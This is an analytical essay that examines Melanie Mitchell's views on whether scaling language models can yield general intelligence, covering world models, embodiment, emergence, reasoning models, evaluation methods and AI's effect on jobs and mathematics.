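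Mitchell is a little firmer in her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, where she argues from the models' bizarre and inconsistent errors that whatever world models they have, if any, "are not like ours". The errors are good evidence that any such world models differ from ours but weaker evidence that there are none, since a causal model with a few strange gaps would also produce strange errors. The general operations that Mondorf and colleagues found inside Qwen are some evidence for world models, although "move the object" on a grid falls far short of a causal model of a street.

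### Does intelligence need a body?

The argument about world models is separate from the one about embodiment, though people often conflate them. A system might learn a good causal model from recordings without ever acting, and a robot might understand very little despite having a body. One can also hold that general intelligence is impossible without a body, that a body only makes learning more efficient, or that a body is irrelevant.

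Only the claim that general intelligence requires a body directly contradicts the scaling hypothesis. If a body merely makes learning more efficient, developers can try to make up for the lack of one by scaling up data and computing power. The questions are then whether enough data exists and who can afford it.

In her 2021 paper on fallacies, Mitchell objected to treating the body as incidental to intelligence. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) summarises a workshop that the Santa Fe Institute held on the subject in April 2022. The participants generally agreed that bodies matter a great deal in human development, but they did not agree on what this implies for AI.

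The psychologist Linda Smith described recording young children as they played with unfamiliar objects beside their parents. The children learned an object's name more reliably if the object was close and in the centre of their view when they heard the name, and holding it helped too. By moving and grasping, children shape the data they learn from. Some participants suggested giving AI systems recordings of what infants see and hear. Smith replied that this does improve learning, but that learning from a child's data is different from having a child's ability to generate useful data in any new setting. Others thought a system must intervene in the world to learn what causes what.

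The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that patients temporarily paralysed by drugs can still think much as before. This is a strong objection to the idea that thinking always depends on current bodily activity, but it does not show that a mind could develop without a body, because the patients had already spent years using theirs.

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave two reasons for optimism about learning without a body. Blind children often learn to use colour words surprisingly well, which suggests that language carries a lot of information about things the learner has never seen. And when researchers labelled the actions in sequences of pictures, such as the steps in making a peanut butter sandwich, models took less time to learn to predict the sequences but did not end up much better at it. This is roughly what one would expect if information about actions made learning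 more efficient but was not necessary, although predicting pictures of a task is easier than performing it.

Mitchell's position in 2026 is close to this. She told Riley that she was agnostic about whether intelligence requires embodiment, but that embodiment "certainly makes learning more efficient". In an interview with Nordell (2025), *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI*, she said that machines train on something like 5,000 times as many words as a child hears by the age of ten. Children may also have built-in capacities for language, and they have a drive to understand things and run their own experiments, such as dropping Cheerios from a highchair to see how people react. The difference in word counts is therefore evidence that people learn more efficiently than machines, but it does not show how much of that efficiency comes from having a body.

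She is more doubtful about moral concepts. She told Nordell that she was not sure how a machine could learn ideas as dependent on context as harm or fairness without acting in the world, but added, "I don't think we know yet." The Yale Review essay goes further than either interview. It says that training on language alone won't suffice because people are embodied, curious and care about the consequences of their actions. These differences are real, but they do not prove that a system that learns differently from people cannot reach general intelligence. The essay is consistent with her agnosticism only if something other than a body could supply what language lacks.

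Whether a body is necessary may also depend on the subject. In the 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell mentioned George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez's theory that mathematical ideas grow out of bodily metaphors. But she also said that "trained on everything" may mean something for mathematics and code, while it is clearly false of everything to do with being human. A system without a body has solved a long-standing Erdős problem, so the claim that a body is necessary looks weak, at least in mathematics, although the ideas in the system's training data came from people with bodies.

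### Social embedding

Mitchell puts even more weight on people's reliance on one another. She told Riley that in many cases humans are not that general, and that the generality they have comes more from their social embedding than from their individual intelligence. For example, someone who cannot set a broken leg can go to a doctor. She made the same point to Nordell, saying that individual humans are not that different from chimpanzees. She thinks language, writing, tools and knowledge passed down from earlier generations set humans apart.

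Mitchell supports this view of the sources of human ability with examples, but neither interview offers an experiment that measures how much each source contributes. The view is also awkward for both advocates and critics of scaling. If no single person is generally intelligent in isolation, it is odd to expect a single model to be, and critics should perhaps compare a model that has tools and colleagues with a person who has them. Advocates can add that a language model learns from the written record of the human culture that Mitchell says makes people intelligent. She accepts that language on this scale captures an enormous amount about the physical and social worlds.

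Learning from a culture's written record does not make a model a participant in that culture. People get corrected, depend on others and suffer when they are wrong, and little of this happens to a model while it learns to predict text. Spiegel makes a related complaint that models learn people's existing concepts but not how to form new ones as people did.

### Would video and robots count as scaling?

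The obvious reply is to train on more than text. Engineers also use "world model" for a separate system that predicts what will happen next from the current state and an action. According to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), computer scientists who see too many limitations in language models are turning to such systems.

Vincent Sitzmann of MIT describes video models as a first glimpse of a "universal simulator" that learns physics from data (MIT CSAIL, *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*). In one project, a model generated a video of someone picking up a mug, and the researchers tracked the simulated hand so that a robot could copy its path. Sitzmann regards this as only a first step. Fortune (2026) reports that video is far more complex than text and harder to collect, label and train on at scale.

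Critics disagree on whether success with images, video and actions would vindicate scaling. Spiegel treats adding such data as a continuation of scaling, and predicts that it will fail in the near term because it joins separate systems instead of starting from interaction with the world. In the 2022 workshop report, Millhouse and colleagues write that adding such data seems like a difference in kind, and that a need for it would vindicate those who emphasise embodiment. Together, these positions are rather convenient for the critics, who can count a failure with video against scaling without counting a success in its favour.

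It would be fairer to decide in advance what counts as scaling. If the hypothesis is that enlarging present methods is enough, it largely covers a network that predicts video much as GPT-3 predicted text, although its supporters would have to give up the claim that text alone is enough. A robot that decides what to try next is a less clear case, because it chooses its own data instead of just receiving more.

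Vafa and colleagues' warning applies to video too. A model could get almost every frame right from local regularities in how hands and mugs usually move. To find out whether it has learned anything about causes, researchers would have to test it on an unusual case, such as a mug glued to the table.

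## Capability, intelligence and what changed in her view after GPT-4

Mitchell suspects that language models use a great many separate rules where people manage with a few general ideas. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) develops this suspicion into a general argument about scale. Mitchell wrote it with David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, and John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University. The three distinguish capability, meaning success at tasks, from intelligence, which they take to be the use of a few compressed concepts to solve many kinds of problem.

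### Three-digit addition

Language model researchers often call an ability "emergent" if it appears suddenly as models grow. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Such jumps encourage advocates of scaling, because a larger model might do things that nobody could have predicted from smaller ones.

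Critics replied that the jump may come from how answers are marked, since a sum with one wrong digit usually counts as completely wrong. Suppose that every answer has three digits and that a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. It then gets the whole sum right with probability p³, so scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. For each doubling of the parameters, the whole-sum score rises by about 6 points at first and then by about 19. The digit score rises by about 19 points and then by about 13, which is much closer to a steady climb. A 2023 study found that smoother measures removed the jump for some abilities, though other researchers doubt that this holds generally.

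Krakauer and colleagues think neither side has settled the matter, because both are arguing about test scores. Emergence requires a compressed description of a system that still predicts its behavior, and in physics it does not have to be sudden. For example, water can be described by the position and momentum of every molecule, but a much shorter description using bulk properties such as mass and pressure still predicts how it will flow.

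A fluid gets its order from simple parts that interact in simple ways, but a language model takes in an enormous amount of structured knowledge from its training text, and its complicated behaviour might come straight from that text without any compact organisation inside the model. A network might get 80% of sums right because it has learned to carry digits, or because it has accumulated thousands of partial rules about particular numbers. To find out which, researchers have to look inside the network, or at least test it on something different. In her 2023 post *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Mitchell had already suggested what to look for: someone who can reason about addition can do any sum, and can quickly learn to add in another number base.

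### "More with less"

The paper's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A capability is emergent only if it depends on a compressed internal description that leaves out most of the detail.
2. A high score, or a sudden rise in scores, does not show that a model has such a description, because memorised text or shortcuts could produce the same result.
3. Intelligence requires more than a collection of capabilities. An intelligent system uses a few compressed concepts, often linked by analogy, to solve many different problems with little effort.
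4. Nobody has shown that language models do this, so their capabilities are not yet evidence of emergent intelligence.

In the paper, Krakauer and colleagues compare the models to calculators. A calculator contains many efficient procedures and has long been better than people at arithmetic. They would not call it intelligent, because it cannot draw an analogy between two of its procedures or adapt one to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician is often rather poor at calculation but can do "more with less". The inverse square law, for example, is a single idea that applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that language models do "more with more".

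Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) gives an example of the difference outside language models. Its writer learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a learner driver brings years of experience of the physical world, but the gap is still very large.

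The second step of the argument is well supported. Mitchell's own experiments found right answers that came with wrong rules, and the Manhattan taxi networks gave good directions from an incoherent map. The calculator comparison is weaker, because a user can ask a language model in one sentence to add in base eight, or to explain gravity by analogy with sound, and cannot ask a calculator to do either. The paper also says there is only weak evidence that the Othello network uses its internal board to choose moves. This understates the result of the experiment in which researchers altered that board and the predicted moves changed to match.

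Someone who values scaling for its results could accept the whole argument and still favor scaling. If a larger model finds a proof or makes the right diagnosis, it may not matter how compactly it stores information. Krakauer and colleagues partly concede this. They expect language models to exceed people in many capabilities and accept that some problems may be solvable only by brute force.

Their best reply is that compressed concepts let a system cope with situations unlike its training, but that is itself a prediction about capability. If a model that does "more with more" could cope with every new situation people put it in, the distinction would still interest cognitive scientists but give a developer little reason to stop scaling.

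The paper does not predict where such a model would fail. The authors write that there is little reason to expect language models to be intelligent, because developers have trained them towards benchmarks. They also admit that they have no theory of which tasks a model can master just by getting larger and which require it to reorganise internally. Their argument shows that high scores are not enough to establish intelligence, but without such a theory it does not put a limit on scaling.

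### From AlphaZero to reasoning models

In a Quanta Magazine interview from about 2021, *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots*, Mitchell said that AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and similar games, did not seem able to transfer their skill to any other domain. She said that parents send a child to chess club hoping the child will learn to think better in general, but that AlphaZero had become better only at chess.

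She was right about those programs, and she was not talking about language models. But she also made broader claims in the interview that have held up less well. She said that AI had never been able to adapt what it learned to many different situations, and that in some ways the field was "not progressing at all".

GPT-4, released in 2023, did not persuade Mitchell that the problem was solved. She wanted evidence of reasoning that went beyond particular examples, and in her team's puzzle tests it did far worse than people. The reasoning models impressed her more, beginning with o3's score on ARC. Her March 2025 column in *Science* was titled "Artificial intelligence learns to reason", though she added "(or does it?)" when she announced it in her newsletter.

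The column, quoted in *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025), explains that developers make a reasoning model by further training an ordinary language model. According to Transformer, much of this further training now consists of practice on problems whose answers a program can check, and this practice accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. Advocates of scaling can point out that this training also benefits from more computing power, while sceptics can point out that predicting more text was not enough.

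By July 2026 Mitchell accepted that the method "works" and "improves things," as she told Quanta Magazine, but she added that the reasoning a model writes out doesn't necessarily reflect what is going on inside it. That may not matter to a developer who wants better answers, but it does matter to anyone who reads the reasoning to find out whether the model has understood a problem.

Mitchell still disputes some claims about AI's capabilities. In September 2025, she published a post called "Magical Thinking on AI" in reply to the columnist Thomas Friedman, who had warned in The New York Times of an approaching superintelligence, relying partly on the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she said that his claims lacked scientific evidence and that training data could explain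 examples such as an AI "teaching itself" a new language.

If the language was in the training data, Friedman's example is no longer mysterious, though the model still learned the language. Mitchell's reply is a good answer to claims of unexplained powers, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is far away.

Mitchell made her clearest concession in an interview with Quanta Magazine recorded in July 2026. Asked what had surprised her most, she said it was how far AI had come just by training on huge amounts of human language and images. "I never would've dreamed it," she said. She had underestimated what this training could do, and advocates of scaling want to scale up much the same kind. But her concession was about capability, and she still did not say that the models understand as people do. She and her collaborators had found, for example, that a chatbot could write a coherent short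 story and then fail in odd ways when asked questions about it.

### When a model has trained on everything

Mitchell's interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, asked whether her old remark about transfer was still true. She replied that large language models have trained on everything, so in some sense they "don't have to transfer anything". Researchers usually ask whether a problem resembles a model's training data or is wholly different from it. But people outside the companies don't know what is in that data, and she said she did not know how to talk about transfer then, especially in mathematics.

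This answer is honest, but it creates a problem for both sides. If a critic can attribute every success to something in the training data, no success could count as transfer, and an advocate cannot claim transfer without knowing what the model has seen. Both can avoid this problem by testing models on problems that are certainly new, such as the 50 puzzles that Mitchell's team wrote for their 2026 study, or mathematical problems that nobody had solved.

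Mitchell has increasingly treated the dispute as one about measurement. In her December 2025 NeurIPS keynote, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she asked for more rigorous methods instead of harder benchmarks. She borrowed the idea of construct validity from psychology. A test has construct validity if it accurately measures the general ability it is meant to measure.

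One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who tapped out the answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse was reading the questioner's face. An AI system has failed a similar check. It did well on questions about scientific diagrams, but researchers found that it could answer them without seeing the diagrams.

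Mitchell has continued to work on this subject. Her website lists talks for September and October 2026, including one on defining and evaluating intelligence and agency and another on how AI researchers and cognitive scientists think about intelligence differently.

Better measurement would help settle what current models can do, but it would not directly settle the scaling hypothesis, which is about future models. In the keynote post, Mitchell complains that people dismiss careful studies of current models by speculating about better ones. Her complaint is fair when someone claims that today's models already reason as people do, but less fair when someone claims that a larger model will, because a model's failure in 2025 is only weak evidence about what models will do in 2027.

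### Replies to OpenAI, and no forecast

Mitchell answers OpenAI's leaders most directly in her essay for The Yale Review. She responds to Ilya Sutskever's claim that predicting text well produces an understanding of the world by pointing to the models' inconsistency. In one study, Apple researchers added irrelevant remarks to simple problems, such as a remark in a problem about picking kiwis that five of them were smaller than average, and several models did dramatically worse. She also quotes Sutskever's own 2025 statement that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed that ChatGPT diagnoses patients better than most doctors. Mitchell replies that such claims are based on benchmarks, not on extended trials in real settings.

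These are replies to claims about what the models can already do. In the essay, she does not dispute the scaling law or argue that larger models will stop improving. She makes no forecast there or in the July interview about when general intelligence will arrive, how likely scaling is to produce it, or which tasks a larger model will never manage. The closest she came was in July, when she said that AI would become incredibly useful to mathematicians and might change their jobs.

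Others have taken firmer positions than Mitchell. Transformer quotes Yann LeCun as saying that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at about 50%. Mitchell told Riley in March 2026 that people very much disagree about whether scaling is enough, without saying who was right. Her caution is reasonable given the field's record of bad predictions, but the drawback is that she doesn't name in advance which abilities scaling won't produce. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin made a similar complaint about advocates of scaling, who they said don't name in advance which abilities will appear.

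### Tasks and jobs

Mitchell's main objection to other people's forecasts is that they confuse tasks with jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would do better within five years. Ten years later, she writes in The Yale Review, AI has replaced no radiologists and there is a serious shortage of them, even though AI systems can beat doctors on medical-image benchmarks. A job is more than a set of independent tasks, because the person doing it has to see how the tasks relate to one another and adapt when something changes.

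The distinction is sound, and radiology shows that a high score on one task is a poor guide to employment. Hinton was plainly wrong about training radiologists, but the shortage of them is weaker evidence about what AI can do. The number of radiologists also depends on how many scans doctors order, on the law, and on who is liable for a mistake, so a shortage could persist even if a machine could do the whole job.

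Software is likely to be a better test. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said models might be six to twelve months from doing everything software engineers do, end to end. His prediction covers a whole job, and the twelve months end in January 2027. Transformer reported in mid-2026 that language models could carry out many long and complicated tasks without supervision but were often unreliable when a task had many steps. As models take on longer pieces of work, the distinction between a task and a job becomes less clear, and Mitchell's objection will depend more on whether models can handle the unexpected.

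Mitchell does not treat the distinction between capability and intelligence as a guarantee against AI replacing researchers. She told Quanta Magazine that her son, who is doing a doctorate in machine learning, is nervous that AI will take over research in the field. Asked whether she would choose the same career today, she said she didn't know.

### Is mathematics another Deep Blue?

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model combined two parts of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried. Mitchell considers this creative. It also reminded her of a discovery program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which she recalled as EURISKO. That program produced hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, and a person had to pick out the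 interesting ones. She wanted to know how many wrong paths OpenAI's model had taken and how it had recognised the right one.

This result prompted her to ask whether success in mathematics is another Deep Blue, a victory that did not have to lead to progress in other areas.

The comparison fits badly in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas large language models also write programs and essays. If nobody had found the answer yet, OpenAI's model could not have copied it from its training data. It may have combined known ideas, as mathematicians also do.

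Mitchell's question still stands for fields other than mathematics. A computer can often check whether a proof is valid, so a developer can train a model on millions of checked attempts, or run thousands of agents and discard the failures. Mitchell pointed out in July that even physics has many open-ended questions that nobody has formulated well and that don't end in anything like a proof. Success in mathematics is good evidence that AI will do well where answers are easy to check, but weaker evidence about how it will do elsewhere.

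It is also unclear whether the unit distance result shows "more with less". Solving an old problem by joining two distant ideas looks like an example. But Strogatz suggested that a system that can draw on all the earlier work and search a great many possible connections may occasionally get lucky, and Mitchell agreed. She noted that the new model works on a much bigger scale than EURISKO did. If it succeeded mainly by trying more combinations, the result is an example of "more with more".

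### Easy things and hard things

In the July interview, Mitchell repeated an old saying in AI that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Pure mathematics is hard for people, so machines might master it long before they master ordinary life.

However, the set of tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines keeps changing. In her earlier interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell gave the example of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Computers once could not read the distorted letters that people read fairly easily, but by the time of the interview they could solve these puzzles, and she named pictures as the harder test. Conversation was another of her 2021 examples, and language models can now converse on almost any topic.

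Reliability is a better example of what remains difficult. In The Yale Review, Mitchell asks how a system that has beaten people at advanced mathematics can sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. Driving is difficult in another way. A language model trained on books about driving still cannot drive a car, as Transformer points out. Waymo's system can, but it needed far more practice than a person does, so the dictum is right about how much training driving takes but not about whether a machine can learn it.
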